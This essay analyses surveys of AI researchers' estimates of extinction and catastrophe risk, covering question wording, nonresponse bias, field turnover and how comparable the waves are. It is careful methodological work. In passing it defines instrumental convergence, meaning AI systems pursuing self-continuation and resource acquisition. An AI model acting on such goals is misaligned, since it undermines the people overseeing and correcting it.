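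Grace's reply justifies asking the question, but it doesn't show that the answers are accurate, and she calls them rough estimates. Dietterich doubts that most respondents do a careful risk analysis. That seems right, since the survey takes about 15 minutes and respondents don't have to defend their numbers.

The results give less support to the idea that these features of the wording inflate the estimates. Dietterich objects to the assumption of HLMI, but only the value question includes it, and that question produced the lowest average. Van Erven objects that the survey specifies no mechanism, but the loss-of-control version, which comes closest to specifying one, produced the highest average. Still, "inability to control" gives very little detail about how humanity might end. A question that described a chain of events and asked for the probability of each might well produce lower estimates,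 since four steps at 50% each multiply to about 6%. It would also leave out any route to catastrophe that the survey's designers hadn't thought of.

Mentioning extinction could still raise the answers in every version, and comparing the versions can't reveal that. When O'Donovan and colleagues put an open question to researchers in 2024, they avoided this problem by mentioning no risks, but they didn't ask for probabilities.

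### When the same words change their meaning

A survey with unreliable levels can still give a reliable trend. Suppose that each average answer A is the sum of what respondents believe, B, and a push from the wording, w. The change between two waves is then:

A₂₀₂₃ − A₂₀₂₂ = (B₂₀₂₃ − B₂₀₂₂) + (w₂₀₂₃ − w₂₀₂₂)

If the wording biases the answers equally in two surveys, the difference between them shows only the change in belief. Mowshowitz relies on this when he calls the 2116 date for full automation meaningless except for comparison with other surveys that use similar wording. AI Impacts keeps its questions almost unchanged for the same reason, and an adapted question is much less useful. The organisers of the Harvard event on existential risk adapted the general version by adding a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded" and offering ranges instead of a blank. *Views on AI Existential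 Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists both changes among the possible reasons why the audience's answers were so much higher than those of AI researchers.

Comparing answers to the same question across years removes the effect of its wording only if that effect stays constant. There is some sign that it can change, because the gap between the predicted dates for automating all tasks and all jobs was 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. Some of that variation must be noise, since only 97 people answered the question about jobs in 2016 and about 200 in 2022.

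Some questions ask for a comparison with the present, so their baseline changes between surveys. AI Impacts asks how much society should prioritise AI safety research *relative to how much it currently does*. The subject had much more attention in October 2023 than in the summer of 2022, so a respondent who answered "more" both times may have wanted a much higher level of priority the second time. The small rise in "more" answers, from 68% to 70%, could therefore understate the change in what researchers wanted.

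The meaning of "advanced AI" is harder to pin down, because ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and people who answered the second had very likely used it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* cites evidence that the chatbot's release significantly affected how researchers saw progress towards human-level AI. Picturing a better chatbot might make loss of control harder to imagine, because a chatbot waits for someone to type, or easier, because a single program can suddenly do so many things. The loss-of-control version of the question contains the phrase "advanced AI systems" and the general version doesn't, so a strong shift in the phrase's meaning should have changed the gap between their average answers. The gap narrowed from 4.8 points to 3.2, which is well within the margin of error, but the 2022 groups were so small that the true change could be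 anything from a narrowing of about 7 points to a widening of about 4.

Both versions of the question use the word "extinction", so comparing them can't show how that word affects the answers. Before 2023 the word was unusual in surveys of computer scientists. After the statement of May 2023 it was part of a public argument with recognisable sides, and a respondent might have written a lower number to avoid sounding like a "doomer", or a higher one because famous colleagues had made the worry respectable. Mowshowitz suspects something like the first effect, because researchers seemed to him to give more moderate answers across the board once the subject had become mainstream. If he is right, a real rise in worry and a new reluctance to express it could have cancelled out and left the median at 5%. AI Impacts already tests its questions by having people think aloud as they answer. By doing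 this with the old questions in every wave, it could learn how respondents interpret them.

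## Who answers, and how the field's membership changed

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in October 2023 did not answer its survey. If opinions about AI affected who answered, the 5% median may misstate how worried researchers were. The trend could also be wrong if worried researchers became more or less willing to take part between waves. The field has also grown so fast that each wave would have covered a largely different group of people even if everyone had answered.

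### The worst case

In 2023, AI Impacts had 18,459 working addresses and received 2,704 answers to the value question. Of those answers, 1,028 (38%) put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. The share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the other 15,755 people would have given such an answer, to 91%, if all of them would have.

The same arithmetic for 2022 gives a range of 6% to 93%, so without further assumptions the data can't show whether concern rose or fell. The median could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because more than half of the group didn't answer.

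Both extremes would require a very strange pattern of responses. The figure could be 6% only if every worried researcher on the list answered, along with only about one in ten of the others. It could be 91% only if every unworried researcher answered, along with only 6% of the worried ones.

A more useful calculation asks how much likelier worried researchers were to answer than their colleagues. Call that ratio k, the share of worried researchers in the survey s, and the true share p. Then:

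s = kp ÷ (kp + 1 − p), which rearranges to p = s ÷ (s + k(1 − s))

With s at 38%, the true share depends on k as follows.

| Worried researchers' chance of answering, compared with others' (k) | True share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds as high | 48% |
| The same | 38% |
| 1.5 times as high | 29% |
| Twice as high | 23% |
| Three times as high | 17% |

The 5% median is sensitive to who answered the survey. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If people with that view were 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else, the true median was below 5%.

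### How much opinions could matter

In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a forum post about the 2023 results, lilly argued that a 15% response rate was too low to support conclusions about AI researchers in general, noting that leading medical journals ask for rates above 60%. Paul Christiano replied that a threefold difference in willingness to answer seemed implausibly large, since the invitation mentioned only progress in AI. The biggest differences between demographic groups were about 1.5-fold, and he thought the effect of opinions was probably no larger. That would put the true share between roughly 30% and 50%.

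A low response rate is normal for this kind of survey. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports a completion rate of 40% after its team approached randomly chosen attendees at AI conferences in person. But that figure counts only people who agreed to give an email address, so it leaves out everyone who refused when approached.

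Another survey suggests that Christiano's limit depends heavily on the invitation being vague. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review But Are Concerned About Resubmission Bias* (2025) surveyed ICLR 2025 participants about peer review. The response rate was 89% among senior area chairs, who help run the reviewing, 11% among reviewers, and about 6% among authors. Some chairs may have felt obliged to reply, but the fifteenfold gap between chairs and authors shows that people's involvement in a subject can greatly affect whether they respond when they know what the survey is about.

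Answers also change greatly when the respondents work on the danger. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers, mostly leaders in AI safety, gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among AI researchers in 2023. The two surveys aren't strictly comparable, since the summit question covered every cause of extinction and came more than two years later. But its 2100 deadline should have lowered the answers, and most of the gap surely comes from who attended, since people who think the risk is small seldom make a career of reducing it and are even less often invited to such a summit.

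So a survey that drew heavily on this group would be useless as a guide to machine learning researchers in general. A modest number of them would distort the results less. If a tenth of the 2023 respondents to the general extinction question had answered like the summit guests, removing them would lower the mean from 16% to about 14%.

### AI Impacts' defence

AI Impacts offers several reasons to think the bias in its own survey is small. One is that the invitation was vague, so most people could not have known that extinction would come up. They could have guessed, though, because the invitation named some of the organisers and linked to earlier waves. In 2022 Grace tried various combinations of logos and affiliations, including that of a well-known AI safety institute, and saw no systematic difference in response, but she was changing other things at the same time and says it was not a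 careful experiment.

Some people may also have opened the survey, disliked it and left. Grace and colleagues count 492 people who opened it without answering anything. These people could see up to three pages of questions, the third of which mentioned extinction. If all 492 had left because they thought the risk was negligible, counting them would reduce the 38% only to 32%. This estimate doesn't include anyone who recognised the survey and never clicked on the link.

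The $50 payment should help because someone who takes a survey for the money doesn't need to care about the subject. It may also attract students and academics more than well-paid engineers. In the pilot, AI Impacts randomly assigned 1,003 people to be offered payment and another 1,003 to be offered nothing, so comparing the two groups could show whether payment changed the range of opinions. But at the survey's overall response rate, each group would have produced only about 150 answers, too few to detect a difference of less than about 11 percentage points in the share of worried researchers. AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more than $50 and measuring the effect. Grace tried $100 in 2022 and found that, "if anything", fewer people responded, so a larger payment may not be enough.

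About 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. AI Impacts calculates that even if the missing 5% at each stage were the least worried people in the sample, the medians for its two kinds of risk question would still be 5%. This largely rules out dropout as an explanation for the 2023 medians, but not for those in 2022, when 27% failed to finish. AI Impacts also argues that if many people had refused to start because they expected questions about extinction, more would have quit on reaching those questions. That is weaker evidence, since the people with the strongest objections would have been the least likely to start.

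Such people do exist, including Thomas Dietterich. In 2024, AI Impacts gave those who declined a link to explain why, and only 12 people used it. Two mentioned consequences of the research that they wanted to prevent, such as support for slowing AI down. Grace takes this as a hint that about 10% of non-respondents may decline because of their opinions, though she doubts the share is that high. If a tenth of non-respondents were unworried people of this kind, and the rest resembled the respondents, the 38% would fall to about 35%.

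Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. These differences matter little for the risk estimates. Academics and industry researchers gave the same medians, highly cited researchers answered much like everyone else, and only about one in ten people on the list were women. Even if no woman in the sample had given 10% or more, correcting the proportion of women would lower the 38% figure by only about two points. The gap for Asia probably made the survey slightly understate researchers' concern, because people who had studied there gave a median of 10% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for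 those from Europe and North America.

But a researcher's employer or citation count does little to predict how worried they are. That makes these differences harmless, but it also makes the comparison a poor test of bias, because two groups could match on all of these traits and still hold quite different views about extinction. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* found only small demographic differences in its comparison for the 2016 survey, but acknowledges that it could not rule out bias from traits that nobody had measured.

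Pollsters often correct an unbalanced sample by weighting, or counting the answers of underrepresented groups more heavily, but they need to know the make-up of the population to do this. Pew Research Center (2025) left its survey of 1,013 American AI experts unweighted because no definitive figures exist for that population. AI Impacts has a list of everyone it invited and could weight its results to match. But weighting by employer or region wouldn't account for differences in opinion between those who responded and those who didn't within each group.

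AI Impacts' best evidence that fear of extinction didn't skew who responded comes from people who had thought little about the subject. The survey asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "very little" or "a little", which the survey illustrates with a topic that has come up in conversation a few times, gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions, the same as the whole sample. These people are unlikely to have spent fifteen minutes on a survey because they feared extinction. Only 10% of respondents said they had given the subject "a great deal" of thought. Even if all of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance and were removed from the sample, 53% of the remaining respondents would still have given it at least that chance, and the median would stay at 5%.

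This is a convincing answer to the charge that activists produced the 5%. It doesn't rule out a milder effect, in which people who find AI a bit unsettling are slightly more willing to answer questions about its future. This bias could affect the whole sample, including the people who had thought least about the subject. Together, these checks make a threefold difference in willingness to answer hard to believe, but they don't rule out a 1.5-fold difference.

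### Whether the bias changed in 2023

A steady bias matters less for the trend than for the level, and how much less is easiest to see in odds, meaning the number of worried researchers for each unworried one. The formula above can be rewritten as:

s ÷ (1 − s) = k × p ÷ (1 − p)

The odds in the survey are the true odds multiplied by k. If k is the same in two waves, it cancels out of the ratio of their odds. A constant k therefore can't turn a rise into a fall or produce a trend when opinion hasn't moved, but it can exaggerate or shrink a change in percentage points. If k is 2, for example, a true rise from 20% to 30% would appear as a rise from 33% to 46%.

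There is good reason to suspect that k changed between 2022 and 2023. By May 2023, AI Impacts had listed nine notable citations of the 2022 survey from that year, five of them in *The New York Times*, including an article headlined "A.I. Is Being Built by People Who Think It Might Destroy Us". A researcher invited in October 2023 was much more likely to know what the survey was for than one invited in June 2022.

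The survey's fame could have biased the results in either direction. Worried researchers might have been keener to respond, while sceptics annoyed by the headlines might have responded to correct them or stayed away to avoid producing more. AI Impacts replies that the 2016 wave had a higher response rate and the same 5% median, when hardly anyone had heard of the organisation. It also notes that adding new venues in 2023 reduced the proportion of people who might have seen the survey before. These points suggest that fame didn't drastically change the results, but because answers cluster on round numbers, the median would not show a moderate change.

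A modest change in who answered the survey could have produced the fall in concern between 2022 and 2023. The share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, a drop of a third in the odds. If worried researchers were 1.5 times as likely as others to answer in 2022, and equally likely in 2023, that alone would produce the whole fall. But this can't be the full explanation, because the answers to the extinction questions stayed level.

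Differences in who answered could hide a rise even more easily. In 2023, 47% of those who saw the general extinction question put the chance at 10% or more. A true share of 52% would have appeared as 47% if worried researchers were about 18% less likely to answer than their colleagues. So a small shift in who replied could have hidden a change in opinion of around five points between the waves. Hiding a 20-point rise would have required worried researchers to be less than half as likely to answer as everyone else.

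### A field that replaced most of its members

The number of authors survey teams could reach shows how fast the field was growing. The 2019 figures come from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate survey that sampled authors from the same two conferences as the early ESPAI waves.

| Survey | Whom the team wrote to | People contacted | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 1,634 | 21% |
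| 2019 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 2,652 | 20% |
| 2022 | A random half of authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 4,271 | 17% |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues | 18,459 | 15% |

Since the 2022 team wrote to only half of the authors, the two conferences must have had at least 8,500 of them, about five times as many as the 2016 team had contacted. (Finding email addresses may have become easier, so the true growth could be somewhat different.)

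With so much growth and turnover, a composition effect could hide a real rise in concern. For example, a conference might have 100 authors, 40 of them worried about AI. Over the next year, 20 of the worried authors take jobs at companies that don't publish their research, and 60 newcomers arrive, 18 of them worried. Now 38 of 140 authors are worried, so the share has dropped from 40% to 27%, although nobody has changed their mind. If ten of the authors who stayed had also become worried during the year, the share would be 34%, and a survey would still show a fall in concern even though everyone who changed their mind had become more worried.

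This matters most for the biggest rise in the ESPAI series, when the share who wanted more priority for AI safety research went from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022. At most a fifth of the authors in the 2022 pool could have been among those contacted in 2016. If 49% of that fifth still wanted more priority for safety research, and 73% of the newcomers did, the total would be 68%. The whole rise could therefore have come from new people. It could equally have come from longtime researchers changing their minds, and only a survey that followed the same people over time could distinguish the two explanations.

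There was less time for turnover between the 2022 and 2023 waves, but AI Impacts added four venues to NeurIPS and ICML. About 58% of the people who opened the 2023 survey had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and the rest had published only at the new venues. The two groups forecast very similar dates. They differed by less than seven months on 35 of the 38 dates that Grace and colleagues compare, and the largest gap, for the automation of all jobs, was about six years on a forecast of 93 years. There is no matching comparison for risk. But if authors from the old venues had still been as worried as the 2022 sample, only 24% of those from the new venues could have given an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, half the rate of their colleagues. A gap that large would be surprising given how similar the two groups' other forecasts were.

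The median respondent in the 2023 survey had worked in their area of AI for five years, so about half had probably entered it after the 2016 survey. Newcomers seem slightly more worried than veterans. Among respondents with at least five years in their field, 54% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. If veterans made up about half of the sample, the figure for newer researchers was about 61%. Even if the share of newcomers had risen from 40% to 60%, that would have raised the overall figure by less than two points. Other measures of seniority don't show this pattern. The figure was 59% for respondents who had started a PhD by 2018 and 62% for those with at least 100 citations, both above the average.

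A move from universities into companies would be harder to detect. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), another report on the 2019 survey, warns that a sample of authors at the top two conferences may underrepresent industry researchers who work on products, because they publish there less often. Among those who do publish and respond, academics and industry researchers give the same 5% median, so a shift from one group to the other wouldn't change it. But people who join a company and stop publishing drop off the list. If the most worried researchers were the most likely to join AI companies' safety teams, or the least worried were the most likely to join their product teams, their absence from the list would look like a change of opinion in ESPAI's results.

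## Other surveys of AI researchers before and after 2023

If ESPAI's median stayed at 5% because of something peculiar to that survey, such as its questions or mailing list, other teams might have found a rise in concern that AI Impacts missed. At least two other teams asked AI researchers about catastrophe before ChatGPT, and at least two more did so in 2024, after the first round of public warnings.

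Baobao Zhang, a political scientist, led a 2019 survey with six colleagues, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) describes a spring 2022 poll of people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* presents Severin Field's survey, and O'Donovan and colleagues ran another survey from University College London (UCL).

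| Survey | When | Who could take part | Answers | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Forecasting AI Progress* | September to October 2019, with a corrected form in March 2020 | 2018 authors at NeurIPS and ICML, plus everyone who answered the 2016 ESPAI | 373 to the value question | 20% of the new contacts, 24% of the 2016 respondents |
| Michael and colleagues | May to June 2022 | Authors of at least two recent papers at the main NLP venues | 327 | About 5% of the 6,323 people eligible |
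| *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* | Apparently 2024 | Mostly NeurIPS authors, with some PhD students and AI safety fellows | 111 | About 10% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June to July 2024 | Authors of AI papers posted to the repository arXiv since 2020 | 4,260, of whom 3,718 answered the open question | 7.6% started the survey; the final data cover 4.3% |

### A dip in 2019

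Zhang's team used ESPAI's value question almost word for word. The median answer for an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%, and the mean was 7%. With this survey included, the median falls from 5% in 2016 to 2% in 2019, then returns to 5% in 2022 and 2023. The mean moves even more, rising from 7% in 2019 to 14% in 2022, then falling to 9% in 2023.

The low figure is probably not due to chance. A median of 2% means that at least half of the 373 people answered 2% or less, whereas in 2023 only 42% of ESPAI respondents answered below 5%. If opinion were the same, random samples of these sizes would differ by that much about once in 300 tries.

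The definition of the machines is a better candidate. HLMI in ESPAI must be able to do every task, but Zhang's team asked its new respondents to imagine machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. Such machines are less powerful, so people might fear them less. The team showed the original definition to the people it had recontacted from 2016, and found no significant difference in outlook between the two groups. But only 84 people from 2016 replied, so the team could have missed a moderate difference.

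The check also compared a summary score, not the probability of the worst outcome. The team assigned the five outcomes 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 points, from best to worst, and weighted the points by each person's probabilities. The typical score was 0.52 in 2016 and 0.59 in 2019. The difference is not significant, and *Forecasting AI Progress* describes researchers' expectations as consistent over the three years.

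That is a fair description of their general outlook, but the score is a poor measure of fear of catastrophe. It treats human extinction as only twice as bad as a mildly bad outcome, and a 5% chance of something extremely good cancels out a 5% chance of extinction. Moving three percentage points of probability from the worst outcome to the neutral one would raise a person's score by just 0.06, so the median probability of the worst outcome could fall by more than half while the score barely changed.

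Zhang's team also compared answers from the same people three years apart, which ESPAI's published comparisons don't do. The team wrote to all 352 respondents from 2016 and, among those who replied, could match 49 with their earlier answers. Their combined forecast for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. This shift was surprisingly large and in the opposite direction from the later ESPAI results, but with so few people it was not statistically significant. One test did find a significant delay among those who estimated the probability for given years, but not among those who estimated the year for given probabilities.

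The team pooled the panel of recontacted people with the new respondents in every analysis of the value question, so the results don't show whether anyone who was worried about risk in 2016 was less worried in 2019.

The 2019 respondents gave earlier dates than the 2016 respondents for 13 of 18 AI milestones, even though the 2019 question required a company or laboratory to achieve the milestone publicly, while the 2016 question required only that one could. They expected AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, compared with 2059 in the 2016 survey. Statistical tests gave conflicting results on how much of this change was real. The probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome nonetheless fell between 2016 and 2019, which suggests that expecting milestones sooner does not automatically make researchers more afraid.

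### A catastrophe as bad as nuclear war

In the 2022 NLP survey, Michael and colleagues asked about catastrophe without asking for a probability. Respondents judged whether an AI system's own decisions could plausibly lead, before the century is out, to a disaster "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". They could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree. The team left out a neutral option to make people take a side, but respondents could also answer that the question was badly posed, that they didn't know enough, or that they preferred not to say.

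The team describes those who agreed as a substantial minority. Improve the News' *Survey* gives the share as 36%, but its headline overstates the result by claiming that these researchers *fear* such a catastrophe. A person can find it plausible that their house will flood this century without fearing it. "Plausible" also has no fixed numerical meaning. One researcher might use it for anything above 1%, and another only for probabilities of 20% or more.

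The statement also describes a different event from ESPAI's. Humanity could recover from a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions of people, so the threshold is lower than extinction. But the statement is stricter about the cause. The AI system's own decisions must lead to the disaster, which seems to exclude a terrorist who gets advice from a chatbot. A faulty warning system that led a government to launch its missiles might count, and it wouldn't need to be as advanced as HLMI.

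The sample was probably less representative than ESPAI's. The team sent a call to members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, handed out stickers at a conference in Dublin, posted on Twitter and emailed 568 of the field's most prolific authors. Anyone who saw the link could take part, and the topics were public. People in the United States made up 58% of respondents but 35% of the association's members, while those in Asia and the Pacific made up 8% of respondents and 26% of members. In ESPAI, people who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates of extinction risk, so the shortage of respondents in Asia may have lowered the 36% figure.

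Large majorities of the same respondents thought that NLP research had been good for the world and would continue to be. Many of those who found a nuclear-scale catastrophe plausible must therefore have been optimistic on balance, as in ESPAI.

Unusually, respondents also predicted how many of their colleagues would agree with each statement in the survey. They were often badly wrong. For example, they greatly overestimated how many believed that making existing systems larger would solve practically any important problem. Repeating the exercise after May 2023 could have shown whether the public warnings changed what researchers thought their colleagues believed, as distinct from what they believed themselves.

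### Concern as a duty

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports the highest figure in any of these surveys. Respondents rated nine statements on a five-point scale, and according to the abstract, 78% agreed or strongly agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (the results table has 77%). Field wrote the statements by using Anthropic's language model Claude to extract common objections from transcripts of 42 interviews that the researcher Vael Gates had conducted with AI experts.

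With 111 respondents, the margin of error is about 8 points either way. About 9% of them were AI safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship in Cambridge that funded the work. Even if all of these researchers agreed, the share among the other respondents would still be about 75%.

However, researchers can agree with the statement without thinking the risk is large, because it only concerns what their profession should care about. People also tend to agree with survey statements, especially when disagreeing would sound irresponsible.

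Field also tested the opposite view, and 43% of respondents agreed that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least 20% of the sample must have agreed with both statements, assuming that everyone rated both. The two views are compatible, just as an engineer might think that newspapers exaggerate the danger of bridges collapsing and still want bridge builders to worry about it. But anyone who cites the 78% as a measure of alarm is counting these people as alarmed.

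Field also asked about familiarity with ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, because these are useful for almost any goal. According to the abstract, 21% of respondents had heard of the term, but the detailed results show that 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. In those results, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The other 37% knew at least a little about it, so with those who knew only the name included, more than 37% had heard of it.

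Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to think the risks overstated, and Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. The correlation is weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are worried about AI have more reason to read about AI safety. The few safety researchers in the sample could also account for much of the correlation, because they knew the vocabulary and were far less likely than anyone else to call the risks overstated.

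The same survey included a small experiment that bears more directly on whether arguments change researchers' minds. Each respondent received one of four short texts at random. Three warned about advanced technology: an excerpt by Stuart Russell, an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a dramatic forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, a *WIRED* article on a more ordinary AI topic, served as a comparison. Respondents then rated the nine statements again.

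Participants who read Russell moved slightly towards concern, but the change was too small to rule out chance. If researchers were sceptical mainly because they were unfamiliar with the arguments, reading him might have had a larger effect. But only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Reading an excerpt for five minutes is also very different from hearing famous colleagues repeat a warning for a year.

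### One worry each

The UCL survey drew on a much wider group than ESPAI did. O'Donovan and colleagues collected 165,226 names from AI papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024, and wrote to a random 99,516 of them. These included scientists from other fields who apply AI tools and social scientists who study AI, although three-quarters of the respondents described their jobs as mostly involving AI. The team did not offer participants payment.

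Its question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" A researcher read a tenth of the 3,718 answers and sorted them into categories, which the team then revised and applied to the rest. Each answer could belong to up to three categories. The existential risk category included 3.4% of the answers, from roughly 126 people.

Similar fears also appear in the separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). The sample answer for disempowerment describes humans gradually losing power as AI systems become more capable, which is close to what ESPAI's extinction questions describe. If all five categories belonged together, they would cover at most 12% of the answers, and less if some answers fell into more than one category.

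Malicious use ranked first in the published list and existential risk ranked sixteenth. A team using broader categories could have put existential risk near the top, but it would probably also have merged malicious, mistaken, excessive and uncritical use into one category, and these together appeared in nearly a quarter of answers. The exact rank of existential risk means little because it depends on how answers are grouped, though existential risk was not the leading worry under either grouping.

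The UCL team presented the result to a general audience in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, subtitled "Our survey suggests not". A question about people's chief worry can't support that answer, because respondents could be concerned about existential risk and still name something else. Even among those who considered artificial general intelligence inevitable (the survey didn't define the term, but it usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking), only about 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't consider it inevitable, so a researcher can evidently expect very powerful AI and still worry more about something else.

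The survey does give better evidence that most researchers were not gloomy in mid-2024, more than a year after Hinton left Google. About 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. But as Tech Brew (2025) points out, the team surveyed researchers before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The results can't show how researchers reacted to those models or to anything later.

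### How 78%, 3% and 5% can all be true

Accurate survey figures can produce headlines suggesting that nearly all AI researchers are worried about catastrophe, or that almost none are.

The same group of researchers could produce all three survey results. Suppose a hundred researchers estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, and 22 answer 0%, 26 answer 1%, 18 answer 5%, 20 answer 10% and 14 answer 30%. The median is 5%, as in ESPAI. The 78 who answered above zero, the same share as in Field's abstract, all think that technical researchers should be concerned, because even a 1% chance of extinction deserves some professional attention. Each of the hundred then names one chief worry. Most choose something they consider certain or already happening, such as fake news or lost jobs, and only three of the most pessimistic choose extinction, which matches the UCL result of 3%.

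The three questions set very different thresholds, so the differences in their results do not mean that anyone in this group contradicted themselves or changed their mind. Field's threshold is only that the risk deserves someone's attention, while the UCL threshold is that it is the respondent's greatest worry.

The hypothetical group shows that the three surveys' results are compatible, but they may describe different people, since the surveys drew on different lists and most of those invited didn't respond to any of them.

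Different definitions of catastrophe can widen the gap further. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, who were not all machine learning researchers, thought that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. These estimates are not directly comparable to a 5% chance with no deadline, because they include less severe events. The experts' examples of a catastrophe were a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. A single large hurricane can cause financial losses that large, so an expert could expect several such catastrophes and still put the risk of extinction at zero.

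### The November 2026 survey

The most recent figure, a majority in favor of slowing or stopping frontier AI development, is the hardest to use. Sandle presents it as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

The word "spread" implies a comparison with an earlier figure, and two are available. In 2023, about 35% of ESPAI respondents chose slower progress. In the 2024 UCL survey, according to Tech Brew, four in ten disagreed that AI should develop as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed. Together with "more than half" in 2026, these figures would form a neat upward trend.

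The trend may not exist, because the two figures measure different things. The UCL figure counts everyone who rejects "as quickly as possible", including any who are content with the present speed. The 2026 figure combines slowing with stopping and concerns only frontier systems, which someone who builds small medical models might be happy to see halted. Respondents might also have had two options or five, which matters because a middle option such as "continue at the current pace" can easily attract a third of the answers.

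The article's summary doesn't include the sample size, the wording of the question, or who recruited the respondents and how. A poll of people who signed up for a workshop on AI risk could produce a majority for slowing down regardless of the year. Without those details, the result is not evidence that researchers' views changed or stayed the same after 2023.

### Which surveys can be compared

Apart from comparisons within the ESPAI series, only Zhang's 2019 survey and the 2023 ESPAI wave come close to a before-and-after comparison. Both teams asked the value question and contacted researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML.

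Concern rose between these two surveys. The median probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome went from 2% to 5%, and the mean from 7% to 9%. The share who gave it at least a 5% chance went from at most half to 58%. From these figures alone, one could easily attribute the rise to ChatGPT or the warnings of 2023.

The 2022 ESPAI wave makes that explanation very doubtful. In the summer before ChatGPT, the median was already 5%, and the mean was 14%, higher than a year later. If researchers became more worried after 2019, they did so before either of the supposed causes. The 2016 median was also 5%, so it is quite possible that they never became more worried and that the milder definition of HLMI made the 2019 figures too low. The comparison makes a large rise between 2019 and 2023 unlikely, but it is too weak to show whether there was a small one.

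The 2022 NLP survey and Field's survey both asked people whether they agreed with a statement about catastrophe, and the share who agreed was 36% before ChatGPT and 78% after it. This difference of 42 points isn't evidence that opinion changed in the two years between the surveys, because the statements were different and a change of question can move the result by even more. For example, Field's survey and the UCL survey were probably only months apart and both drew heavily on academics who publish on AI, but they produced figures of 78% and 3%.

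The results from 2024 have no earlier counterpart, so they can serve only as baselines for future surveys. The NLP statement is more promising for measuring change because it has a result from just before ChatGPT and a clear rule for who counts as a member of the field. Anyone could put it, with the same wording, to the people who meet that rule today.

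## Asking the same people again, and polling conference audiences

Finding out whether individual researchers changed their minds requires surveying the same people more than once. Zhang's team did this on a small scale in 2019. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, began doing it on a larger scale in 2025, but that was two years after the first round of public warnings.

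### What a panel can detect

A panel can detect a small change with far fewer people than a repeated cross-section. Because researchers' estimates of AI risk vary so widely, drawing a fresh sample for each wave adds a lot of noise to the comparison. In a panel much of the noise cancels out, because someone who answered 60% last year will probably give a similar answer this year. Suppose that n people answer in each wave, that their answers have a standard deviation of σ both times, and that a person's two answers have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the change in the average is then:

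- With fresh samples: 2σ² ÷ n
- With a panel: 2σ²(1 − ρ) ÷ n

If ρ is 0.8, a panel of 300 people measures the change as precisely as two fresh samples of 1,500 people each.

But a panel tends to become less representative the longer it runs. Some members drop out, and researchers who enter the field after recruitment can't join. Answering questions about AI every month may also make members think differently from colleagues who rarely consider the subject.

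### Who is on the panel

The Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) started in June 2025 and will run for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts took part in the first three waves. They were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists, so the "median expert" in LEAP's results is not the median machine learning researcher. LEAP also puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters, who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, and to about 1,400 members of the public.

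More than half of the computer scientists are professors, and their median citation count is 7,100. Experts get five or six questions a month and spend a median of 44 minutes on them, compared with about 16 minutes for the whole of ESPAI. They explain their reasoning in writing. The Institute pays them up to $2,000 a year and awards prizes for accuracy. These incentives may encourage careful thought about next year's cybercrime losses, but they can hardly do the same for questions about the state of humanity in 2100.

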